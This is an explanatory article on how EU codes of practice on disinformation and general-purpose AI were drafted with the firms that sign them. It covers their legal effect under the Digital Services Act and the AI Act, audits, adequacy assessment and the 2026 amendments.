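# Codes of practice drafted with the firms that sign them: the EU codes on disinformation and general-purpose AI

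## What is a co-regulatory code of practice, and why let firms help write it?

In European Union technology policy, a code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that shows how a firm can meet broader aims or legal duties. Organisations that accept all or part of a code sign it and become signatories. The EU has used such codes with large technology firms, first on illegal hate speech in 2016 and later on disinformation and AI. The Code of Practice on Disinformation (the disinformation code) covers false and misleading content on social networks, search engines and advertising systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the AI code) covers companies that build AI models like those behind ChatGPT. Firms that would later sign these two codes helped decide which commitments they would contain.

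### From self-regulation to law

Codes fall on a scale from self-regulation to ordinary law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), a law on television and video services, defines self-regulation as a voluntary initiative in which businesses, campaign groups or associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves", then monitor and enforce them. The first disinformation code, from 2018, was close to this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had pressed for it, but no statute backed it. Böswald (2025), in *Soft Law, Hard Risks?*, notes that the platforms did most of the drafting and largely set their own obligations.

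Under co-regulation, the law sets the duties, and a public body oversees rules that private parties help write. The state can step in if the scheme misses its objectives. For example, under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an industry body called Scope Europe submitted a code of conduct for cloud providers, and data protection authorities approved it.

The legislature writes the duties in an ordinary law, and they bind every firm in scope, whether or not it agrees. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to keep a repository of all the advertisements they show. A code can address the same problem as a law, as the disinformation code does with its measures on how to build such a repository for political advertising.

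The European Parliament, Council and Commission were once much warier of co-regulation. Their *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". A code on disinformation would have been hard to reconcile with that rule, because it bears directly on freedom of expression. But the institutions replaced the agreement in 2016, two years before the first disinformation code. During the negotiations, the digital-rights network EDRi objected that the proposed text did not mention non-legislative measures and so dropped the old restriction on them.

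### Two laws, two codes

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, meaning online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must regularly assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. A company that places such a model on the EU market is a provider. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of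 the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the large-scale harm that such models could cause. They must test their models, assess and reduce this risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Commission enforces both sets of duties. Its AI Office organised the AI code and supervises providers. The member states sit on the AI Board under the AI Act, and their national regulators sit on the European Board for Digital Services. Outside government, interested parties include civil society groups, researchers, fact-checkers, advertisers and rights-holders (authors, publishers and others who own copyright in works that providers may use for training).

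Platforms and advertising firms first signed the disinformation code in 2018. Between May 2021 and June 2022, a larger group of 34 organisations negotiated a stronger version. It contains 44 commitments and 128 measures, which are the specific actions listed under the commitments. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the Board for Digital Services endorsed it as a "code of conduct", the Digital Services Act's name for such a text. This took effect on 1 July 2025.

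Thirteen unpaid, independent experts wrote the newer AI code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs, and they began work in autumn 2024. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

### How codes entered the AI Act

Codes of practice for general-purpose models were a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament each wanted to add some, but neither proposed codes of practice. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI through a later Commission act. The Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for "foundation models",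 the usual term at the time.

The two institutions then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations with the Commission. By autumn 2023 they were moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for more powerful models. Google (2023) argued against the tiers in a paper to the negotiators, calling them "out of step with international co-regulatory approaches". In November three governments also turned against the plan. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary published that month by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes their change of position to pressure from AI companies in those countries.

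In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document with information such as the model's size, intended use, known limits and the results of bias and security tests. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. After an observation period, sanctions could follow if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the breach, but only after a further impact assessment.

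The Act the negotiators adopted instead contains binding duties, fines and a two-tier system that the three governments had explicitly opposed. It uses codes to spell out the duties, whereas the governments had wanted codes to replace them. The negotiators already had a working model in the 2022 disinformation code. According to Zenner and Kutterer, in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, Thierry Breton, then a member of the Commission, was the main person to suggest codes, and he took the idea from that code. The talks left no public record, so this account rests largely on the word of Kai Zenner, who took part in them at technical level as an adviser to a member of the Parliament.

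Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, regard the GDPR's codes of conduct as perhaps a closer precedent for the general-purpose AI code than the disinformation code. Both could have been models, with the disinformation code supplying the political idea and the GDPR much of the legal wording.

### The case for involving firms

An engineer can learn very little from a duty to "mitigate systemic risks". Somebody has to turn it into specific tests, documents and deadlines, and the industry's lawyers and its academic critics agree on this. Padova and Thess (2024), in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for a technology trade association, call the AI Act's duties for providers "extremely vague". Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, makes the same criticism of the platforms' duties and worries that firms will interpret them to suit their business.

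A code can be specific and still be fairly easy to revise. Griffin compares codes with the other ways of supplying the detail. Courts are slow. Five years after the GDPR took effect, the EU's highest court was still clarifying whether Meta had a lawful basis for its targeted advertising. Guidance from the Commission is quicker, but it lets an executive body decide contested questions about speech. Amending the statute takes years of negotiation, and less than a year after the EU passed the Digital Services Act, commentators were pointing out that it had not anticipated generative AI.

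Codes are not always quick to write, though. The 2022 disinformation code took just over a year to negotiate, well beyond the Commission's timetable, partly because of the war in Ukraine and partly because so many parties took part. The AI code took less than a year. Six years after the GDPR entered into force, Padova and Thess counted only two transnational codes and six national ones under it, and they suspect that a costly and burdensome approval procedure put firms off. Codes seem to get written quickly only when a regulator pushes for them, as happened with both the disinformation code and the AI code.

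Another argument for involving firms is their knowledge. Few companies build general-purpose models, and Padova and Thess argue that those companies understand the technology in a way the regulator does not yet. Their client's members stood to gain from this argument, but in August 2024, with drafting about to begin, the AI Office did still have to recruit a substantial part of its planned 140 staff. Padova and Thess also warn that an over-detailed code would ignore differences between firms and soon go out of date. These are good reasons to question firms closely and show them drafts, but weaker reasons to let them write the text, since a drafter from outside the industry can ask for the same information.

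The remaining argument is that firms are more willing to comply with a code they helped write. The European Parliament and Council said in 2018 that measures in the public interest work better with "the active support of the service providers themselves". They appealed to experience and cited no study. In the same passage, they reported that a "legislative backstop", the prospect of binding law if the code fails, had been important in getting firms to comply. If so, some of the compliance that people credit to a sense of ownership may come from the threat of legislation.

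### What can go wrong when firms draft

Scholars of regulation call it capture when a regulator, or a rule-making process, comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because whoever drafts the rules decides which options everyone else debates. In one commitment in the disinformation code, which Griffin quotes as a promising start on safer design, signatories agree to "outline how they design" their products to reduce the reach of disinformation. A signatory can meet that wording by describing its current design well. A drafter from outside the industry might have listed design changes and asked firms to explain any they rejected.

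The effects can outlast the code. Griffin draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who uses the term "legal endogeneity" to describe how courts tend to interpret open-ended rules in light of practices the industry has already developed. A firm that helps write down "best practice" may therefore be helping to set the standard a court later judges it by.

A firm may know better than the regulator what a safeguard costs and whether it is feasible, but it also has a reason to overstate the difficulty, and an understaffed regulator can't easily check. Böswald warns that well-resourced platforms can steer a code towards what is feasible for them and away from the public interest, while civil society groups and small firms often lack the staff to follow the talks. Griffin cites work by Harbinja and Karagiannopoulos on how dominant companies first resist rules, then accept them and finally call for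 more, in a pattern close to collusion that lets them jointly offer regulators a lower standard. Small competitors may then have to follow technical practices designed by and for the biggest companies.

A voluntary code may fail to attract firms. Padova and Thess write that the AI code's procedure and content "need to be attractive", or providers will stay away and rely on their own compliance systems. Critics expect firms to commit only to the minimum when a code is voluntary. According to Zenner and Kutterer, who favour codes, many reviewers of the 2018 disinformation code had that impression of it.

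Some critics worry more about the state than about the firms. Böswald observes that informal codes give public authorities a way to influence what platforms do with lawful speech, without the debate that a statute would require. The Council of Europe's *Self- and Co-regulation* is hopeful about such schemes for the internet, but says that the power to legislate and punish must stay with the state. A code that the Commission encourages, negotiates over and then uses in enforcement is somewhat at odds with that principle.

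Griffin sets out most of these objections but is still cautiously optimistic, for a good reason. The Digital Services Act's vague duties are already in force. Without a code, each platform would decide for itself what those duties mean, subject to an audit by a private company and whatever the Commission had time to examine. A flawed code with outside participants could improve on that, even if it fell well short of what a legislature might have written, though much depends on who drafts it.

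### Writing, commenting, refusing

When people say that firms "helped to write the code", they can mean that the firms had the power to write the text, to comment on someone else's text, or to refuse to sign the finished version.

Whoever drafts a code chooses the starting point and decides what to do with objections. For codes under the Digital Services Act, Griffin reads the law as requiring that "private actors hold the pen", though she adds that the Commission might provide the ink. The 2022 disinformation code fits that description, since the signatories drafted it with the help of a facilitator they had hired, after the Commission had published detailed guidance on what it expected. For the AI code, the AI Office assigned the drafting to the independent chairs.

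A comment's influence on a code depends on the commenter's access to the drafters and the drafters' willingness to act on it. The AI Act allows providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and other stakeholders may "support the process". Padova and Thess take the difference in wording to mean that providers' comments should carry more weight, and the AI Office did invite providers to separate workshops.

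Firms can influence a code even if they don't help draft it, because they can refuse to sign. The possibility of refusal can shape the text in advance, since drafters who want signatures have to guess what the firms will accept. How much power this gives a firm depends on what happens if it stays out. If nothing happens, the firm can hold out for almost any concession. If staying out brings closer scrutiny, or rules that the Commission writes alone (which the AI Act allowed for if no adequate code was ready by August 2025), the firm has reason to accept a stricter text. Civil society groups and rights-holders had no equivalent power over the AI code, because they could comment on every draft but only providers could sign it.

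## What does a firm take on in law when it signs?

Signing either code gives a firm no new statutory duty. It affects how the firm can show that it meets its existing duties under the Digital Services Act or the AI Act, and how much scrutiny it faces. A very large platform that signs the disinformation code gives its yearly auditor more to examine, whereas a provider that signs the AI code can expect fewer questions from the regulator than one that doesn't sign.

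### The disinformation code as a way to reduce risk

Article 45 of the Digital Services Act is the legal basis for codes of conduct. When a significant systemic risk affects several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them, along with public authorities, civil society groups and others, to help draw up a code with specific measures against that risk. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission and the Board for Digital Services should aim for clear objectives, performance indicators and regular reports from the participants. The article itself gives them little power to enforce a code. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board may "invite" them to take the necessary action.

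The pressure comes from the platforms' duty under Article 35 to reduce systemic risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Article 35(1) lists eleven kinds of measure, from redesigning a service to labelling deepfakes. Point (h) is cooperation with other platforms through codes of conduct. But these are only examples of what a platform's measures "may include", so a platform can satisfy Article 35 without joining any code.

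The European Parliament and Council explained how codes relate to a platform's legal duties in recital 104 of the Digital Services Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. If a very large platform joins a code and complies with it, that may count as an appropriate measure for reducing risk. If it refuses the Commission's invitation to take part "without proper explanations", the refusal could count, where relevant, in deciding whether the platform has infringed the Act. Taking part does not by itself create a presumption that the platform complies with the Act.

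Refusal is therefore not an infringement. A platform that gives a decent reason for refusing, such as having its own measure that works better, has provided the explanation the recital calls for. Recital 103 also protects the freedom to decide whether to participate, although it adds that very large platforms' participation is important in certain circumstances. On the text alone, Böswald seems right to describe such instruments as formally voluntary, with possible "de facto legal consequences", and to treat the boundary between cooperation and enforceable duty as an open question.

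The European Commission used stronger language when it endorsed the code in February 2025, calling it a benchmark for determining whether platforms comply with the Act (*Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025). It later tied this benchmark specifically to Article 35 in a notice about platforms' reports (European Commission, 2025). The legal benefit to platforms is fairly modest. According to EUbusiness (2025), "full adherence" to the code may count as an appropriate measure for reducing risk, so a platform that accepts half the commitments presumably has less to rely on.

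Some observers take the benchmark idea further. Democracy Reporting International argues in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025) that a platform outside a code must show that its own measures are at least as effective. Stephan Mündges, of a European fact-checkers' network, argues much the same in Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*. He says that if Meta replaced fact-checking in Europe with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections, it would have to show that the notes work.

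The Commission may well argue this way in a case. But Article 35 requires effective measures and does not require them to match those in a code. Two years later, when the legislature wanted to put a burden of proof on firms outside a code, it wrote one into the articles of the AI Act.

### The yearly audit

The firmest consequence of signing the disinformation code comes from Article 37, which requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and "any commitments undertaken" under a code of conduct. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result.

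The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the auditor must add recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it declines to follow a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it has done instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information. Under Article 41, the platform's compliance officers must also monitor whether it keeps its code commitments.

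The commitments in the disinformation code became auditable on 1 July 2025. According to the signatories' own Transparency Centre, the text is the same as in 2022 apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble. Platforms had negotiated the commitments as voluntary ones, but an auditor could now find that a platform had failed to meet them. The platforms did have a chance to reconsider before this change, because they filed new subscription documents in January 2025.

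The Commission and the Board also called on the signatories to develop the code's rapid response system, through which outside groups can alert platforms to urgent cases around elections (IRIS Legal Observations, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The same call covered "structural indicators", which are meant to measure how much disinformation circulates.

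Breaking a commitment in a code does not in itself infringe the Act. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act's obligations, but a code's commitments are not among them. A broken commitment can lead to a fine only indirectly. A platform that simply ignores its auditor's recommendations breaches Article 37, and one that named the code as its answer to disinformation but did not follow it may struggle to show that it took effective measures under Article 35. If the Commission finds such a breach, the platform must draw up an action plan. Recital 145 allows that plan to include adherence to a code, so a firm that had refused to join a code could later offer to join it as part of its plan.

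The audit rule gives a cautious platform a reason to accept fewer commitments, since it cannot fail an audit on, for example, a fact-checking commitment it never accepted. Articles 35 and 37 apply only to very large platforms, so this does not affect smaller signatories or those that are not platforms, such as fact-checkers. For them, the code has much the same legal force as it had in 2022.

### The AI code and the presumption it does not give

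The main rule for general-purpose AI models is Article 53(4) of the AI Act. Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets the duties that apply to every provider. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55(2) repeats the rule for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes both paragraphs in a marked-up copy of the current law.

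A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers, so a regulator that disagrees has to show that the provider does not comply. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when the duties on their providers began to apply in August 2025.

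The AI code does not create a presumption of conformity, though people often credit it with doing so. Article 53(4) attaches that presumption only to standards, and the code's own statement of objectives warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The legislature confirmed this in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act. The recital describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

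If a signatory carries out every test in the safety and security chapter and the Commission still thinks the firm missed a serious risk, the firm can offer its adherence to the code as evidence that it complied with the Act. This is good evidence, because the Commission has found that the code covers the Act's duties. But the Commission can weigh it against everything else it knows and find an infringement without having to rebut a presumption of compliance.

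Providers that decline to sign the code must make their own case that they comply with the Act. In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission (2025) says it expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. It suggests that they could do so with a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with those in the code. However, this is only an example in an online FAQ, and Article 53(4) leaves providers free to show compliance in another way.

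The code can also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it must take into account commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. Lawyers usually read this as a reason to reduce the fine. That makes sense for a firm that kept its commitments and still breached the Act. But the article refers to commitments "made", and it would be strange to reduce a firm's fine for commitments it then ignored. As under the Digital Services Act, the Commission fines firms for breaking the law, and a broken commitment matters mainly as evidence that they did.

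### Adequacy and general validity

Under Article 53(4), a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code must show that it complies by other means. The AI Act of 2024 did not make clear who approves a code, because Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In the first, the adequacy assessment, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and published their finding. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. An implementing act is a binding legal measure, and a committee of member-state representatives had to vote on the Commission's draft.

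If only the second procedure counted as approval, signatories would have had nothing they could formally rely on until the Commission passed an implementing act. The wording favours that reading, since "approve" appears only in the second procedure, and at one point the Commission appeared to take the same view in its FAQ.

The argument that an adequacy assessment is enough draws on other EU law. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may later give the approved code general validity as a separate step. Codes under the Digital Services Act also get their status from a published assessment, with no implementing act. If the AI Act follows the same pattern, providers can use a code to demonstrate compliance once it has been assessed as adequate, and an implementing act is needed only to give the code some greater effect. This reading is the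 more convincing one, and the Commission came to accept it. In guidelines of July 2025, it stated that providers could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. The two bodies published their positive assessments of the AI code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

It was never clear what general validity would have added to the AI code. Under the GDPR, it can extend a code across the whole Union after a single authority has approved it, but the AI code was EU-wide from the start. Article 53(4) of the AI Act expressly allows firms outside an approved code to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and a Commission measure could hardly have overridden that. This counts against a more ambitious reading, in which general validity would have made the code the only acceptable way to demonstrate compliance for every firm, signatory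 or not. That would have turned a voluntary text into something close to a regulation. The Commission did not use its power to grant general validity when it recognised the code in 2025.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The legislature has since deleted the provision on general validity. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes with such limited legal effect do not strictly need an implementing act. They also confirmed that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which settles the argument over approval in favour of the adequacy assessment. The drafting is a little careless. Article 53(4) still contains the word "approved", although Article 56 no longer contains a procedure of that name, and the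 recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it must mean Article 55(2). The *Article 56* page on the website EU AI Act prints the deleted paragraph after its replacement, as if both were in force.

The second change is that the Commission now decides alone whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Previously, the AI Office and the Board made the assessment jointly. Replacing the AI Office with the Commission matters little, because the Act already defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The change matters more for the Board, which now only advises on adequacy, although it still monitors with the Commission whether codes achieve their objectives. The new paragraph does not withdraw the assessments of August 2025, so signatories can continue to rely on the AI code.

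The amendment did not change the Commission's power to write common rules. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt binding rules for applying Articles 53 and 55 if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The first condition can no longer be met, because the code was ready in time. The second is less clear, because the deadline might apply to it too, in which case the power has lapsed. The more natural reading is that the deadline applies only to the first condition, so the Commission could still write common rules if it later found a revised code inadequate. It would also need to get the rules through the committee of member states.

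The amendment slightly helps a provider that stays outside the code. The Commission can no longer try to extend the code to that provider by declaring general validity, and it has no ground to impose common rules as long as the code remains adequate. The provider must still show adequate alternative means of compliance. The Digital Services Act has never given the Commission an equivalent of either power. Under Article 35(3) of that Act, the Commission may issue guidelines recommending measures against specific risks, after a public consultation, but these do not bind platforms as a regulation would.

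### What signing the AI code brings in practice

Most of the practical benefit of signing comes from the Commission's enforcement policy rather than the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offers signatories "streamlined compliance", more predictability and less administrative work. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. Providers that do not sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how those providers comply. That is a fair reason, but it also serves the Commission's interest in getting firms to sign.

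These assurances are weaker than a presumption of conformity, because the Commission can revise an enforcement policy without changing the law. A signatory's commitment is also fairly weak. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign the form, but the company can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the code at least once every two years and may then update it, in which case signatories can decide whether to sign the new version. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the code for the duties in that chapter and must demonstrate compliance with them in another way.

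The Commission also promised signatories some patience. The code came out barely three weeks before providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place. If a signatory did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat it as having broken the code. It would assume good faith and help the firm to comply. The FAQ gives no end date for this leniency, but a natural one is 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce those duties under the AI Act, including by fines, began.

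This good-faith year gave signatories only a limited advantage, because firms that had refused to sign could not be fined during those twelve months either. Signatories got a cooperative relationship with the AI Office while they finished implementing the code, and some assurance that it would not hold early gaps against them later. The difference in treatment has mattered more since August 2026, because the Commission can now compel a provider that has not signed to answer its questions, and fine it if its alternative means of compliance are inadequate.

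The table compares the legal position under each code as of December 2026.

| | Disinformation code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Digital Services Act, Articles 35, 37 and 45 | AI Act, Articles 53, 55, 56 and 101 |
| Value of adherence | May count as a measure to reduce systemic risk | Helps to demonstrate compliance |
| Presumption of conformity | No | No |
| Who checks commitments | An independent auditor, every year, for very large platforms | The Commission, with the AI Board |
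| Effect of refusing | May count against a platform that gives no proper explanation | Provider must show adequate alternative means |
| Commission's fallback | Guidelines | Common rules, if it finds the code inadequate |
| Maximum fine for breaching the law | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

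## How did platforms and others write the disinformation code?

Platforms and the advertising industry wrote the 2018 disinformation code, and outside groups could only comment on it. In 2021 fact-checkers, campaign groups and small technology firms joined them to draft its replacement. The Commission also gave the drafters much more detailed instructions than in 2018, and the Digital Services Act was going through the legislature at the time.

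### The first code

In April 2018 the Commission published a policy paper on online disinformation and convened a forum to turn its objectives into a code. The forum's working group of large platforms, their trade association and the main advertising bodies wrote the text. Its Sounding Board, a separate group of media organisations, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics, advised on the drafts and gave an opinion at the end.

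The working group produced its first draft in July. The Sounding Board asked for concrete commitments, measurable indicators, a way to deal with breaches and "clarity on who commits to what", the European Commission (2018) reported. By mid-September the working group had revised the draft so that platforms would disclose who had paid for a political advertisement and how much, and would cooperate with a planned network of fact-checkers.

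The two groups met on 17 September, nine days before they were due to hand over the final text. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), the Sounding Board still could not support the draft. Some members also objected on free speech grounds, including over who would decide what counts as disinformation. The representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists walked out.

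Those who stayed discussed a list of possible changes, including one to the commitment to keep advertising away from disinformation websites. The Sounding Board wanted the commitment to cover every site that spreads disinformation, not only "imposter" sites that misrepresent who they are. The Commission had suggested much the same change, but the final commitment still gave misrepresentation as its example of the behaviour platforms should act against. Agence Europe's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation adopted by multiparty forum despite divisions* described the final code as very similar to the July draft.

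*The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-called Code of Practice* (2018), delivered on 24 September, found "no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives or KPIs" (key performance indicators) in the text. It said this left no way to monitor progress, and that the text had "no compliance or enforcement tool". Citing the EU's definition of self-regulation, the board's members concluded that the text was "by no means self-regulation" and that the platforms had not delivered a code of practice. They asked the Commission to monitor the situation closely and report in early 2019, and suggested the coming European elections as a test case.

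Some board members had a commercial interest in a critical opinion, because broadcasters and publishers compete with platforms for advertising. But academics and fact-checkers also sat on the board, and the opinion was unanimous. The opinion was slightly unfair about enforcement, since the code did provide for outside review of signatories' yearly reports and, as a last resort, expulsion. The working group's spokesperson, Siada El Ramly, defended the code in a statement carried by the trade association AIM as a non-regulatory "first step" that an expert group had recommended.

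### What the reviews of 2020 and 2021 found

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several trade associations signed the code in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The Commission counts 15 commitments in the code, although Brookings counts 21.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credits the code with some changes. Before the 2019 European elections, for example, the main platforms labelled political advertisements and put them in searchable libraries, for the first time in the EU. The Commission sorted the code's shortcomings into four groups. First, signatories applied the code unevenly across platforms and countries. Second, they had no uniform definitions. Third, the code did not cover some important problems, such as political advertising aimed at very narrow groups of voters. Fourth, because the code was self-regulatory,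 membership was voluntary and there was no independent oversight.

On advertising, the Commission found that platforms had concentrated on the "low-hanging fruit" of imposter websites. It was unclear whether they had done anything about sites that were open about their identity but persistently spread disinformation. The Sounding Board had tried to prevent this problem.

The platforms had also agreed to develop a definition of issue-based advertising, which promotes a position on a subject such as health or the economy, but only Facebook did so. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but platforms gave this kind of figure for the whole world, so the Commission could not judge what their work had achieved in the EU. The signatories failed to engage an outside reviewer, which the Commission called a breach of the code. The only remaining way to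 enforce the code was expulsion, which would work only if signatories were willing to expel one of their peers.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and policy, reported on the code in 2021. It attributed the missing review to the signatories' lack of a common representative, which made it hard for them to agree on who should carry it out and how. Its main criticism was that signatories reported only outputs, such as the number of advertisements they had rejected. The Commission could not verify these figures and had no baseline to compare them with. In reports on the COVID-19 pandemic, Google said it had blocked or removed more than 82.5 million related advertisements in eight months of 2020, while Twitter said it had found no promoted tweets containing misinformation. These figures do not show which company had the bigger problem or dealt with it better. The auditors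 concluded that platforms were not being held accountable, and noted that none of the earlier evaluations had led to a change in the code.

### The rewriting of 2021 and 2022

On 26 May 2021, the Commission published guidance setting out what it wanted from a new code (European Commission, 2021). In its questions and answers on the guidance, it asked for precise indicators broken down by member state, common reporting templates, a public website for the results and a permanent task force. It also wanted platforms to change their services, for instance by warning users who had interacted with content that fact-checkers later found false, and by designing the services to limit the spread of disinformation.

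The existing signatories began drafting soon afterwards and hoped to finish by the end of the year. The Commission encouraged other organisations to join them by 15 November. After that date, an organisation could still sign the finished code but could not help to draft it (European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2021)). In December the Commission announced that 26 prospective signatories had joined the drafting, including platforms, advertising firms, fact-checkers, researchers and companies that make tools against disinformation. It also gave the drafters until the end of March 2022 (European Commission's *Revision of the Code of Practice* (2021)). They presented the code on 16 June.

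Organisations therefore entered the drafting as prospective signatories. A digital-rights group that wanted to influence the text but did not intend to sign it was in much the same position as the Sounding Board in 2018, and in some ways a worse one. According to Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, the drafters did not meet outside groups until 1 February 2022, two months before the new deadline.

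Four groups, including Liberties and EDRi, criticised that meeting in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on Stakeholder Inclusion in the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022). They had received only selected parts of the draft, shortly beforehand, and nobody had told them which signatories would attend. The agenda listed presentations by the signatories, but there were none, and the organisers expected the guests' comments to provide the substance. The groups asked for the whole draft and enough time to read it.

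### What the honest broker could do

The signatories hired a consultancy, Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA), to facilitate the drafting, and Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University in Milan, to act as "honest broker" (European Commission, *Disinformation*, 2022). They do not seem to have done so entirely by choice. Zenner and Kutterer write that the Commission's disinformation team "strong-armed" the participants into appointing an independent academic to chair the process.

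VVA knew the code well because it had evaluated the first version for the Commission in 2020. It had recommended backing the code with sanctions, so it was not an obvious choice for firms that wanted a lenient code. But the firms whose performance it had evaluated were now among its clients.

Pollicino (2023), in *In the Regulatory Race, the EU Is Beating the US*, describes his role as "honest broker, facilitator and coordinator of the drafting process". This gave the signatories the central organiser they had lacked under the first code. The organisations he worked with wanted very different things. Paula Gori of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers, writes in MediaLaws' *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* that the work took "very strong negotiation skills". She describes platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and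 campaigners sitting in the same room "with the same pen".

A broker in this position can propose compromises and keep the talks moving, but he can't make a platform accept a commitment. Neither Pollicino nor the Commission mentions any power to overrule the signatories, and each signatory could decline parts of the finished text. Most of the outside pressure came from the Commission, through its guidance and the prospect of the Digital Services Act.

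Pollicino (2023) later argued, in *Asimmetrie valoriali transatlantiche tra self-regulation, hard law e co-regolazione*, that a code needs clear objectives, measures to achieve each of them, indicators to check the results, and a way to keep the document up to date. He regards the first code as a partial failure. De Gregorio and Pollicino (2024), in *The European Approach to Disinformation*, blame the Commission for delegating the writing of that code to the platforms without setting objectives. This is a little harsh, since by the Sounding Board's count the Commission had set nine objectives in April 2018. The two scholars also have a stake in the matter, since Giovanni De Gregorio helped to facilitate the drafting of the replacement code.

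The broker did not make the process open to outsiders. In 2018 the Commission had published minutes of the forum's meetings, and the Sounding Board's opinion appeared alongside the code. In the second round, ACT, the association of commercial broadcasters that had walked out in 2018, complained of secrecy, late documents and "particularly egregious" confidentiality clauses. ACT had long criticised the platforms, but EU DisinfoLab (2022), a research group that welcomed the new code, raised a similar problem. It decided not to sign, mainly because it lacked staff and money, but it also objected that signatories had to sign non-disclosure agreements, which could limit its freedom to criticise the code in public. Outside groups had gained a share in the drafting, but the process is much harder to reconstruct, and it is rarely possible to tell who proposed a particular sentence or had it removed.

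### From a promise to a number

The code's 34 signatories in June 2022 included Meta, Google, Twitter, TikTok and Microsoft. Most measures under its 44 commitments have two kinds of reporting requirement. A qualitative reporting element is a written account of what the signatory has done, and a service-level indicator is a figure for a particular service.

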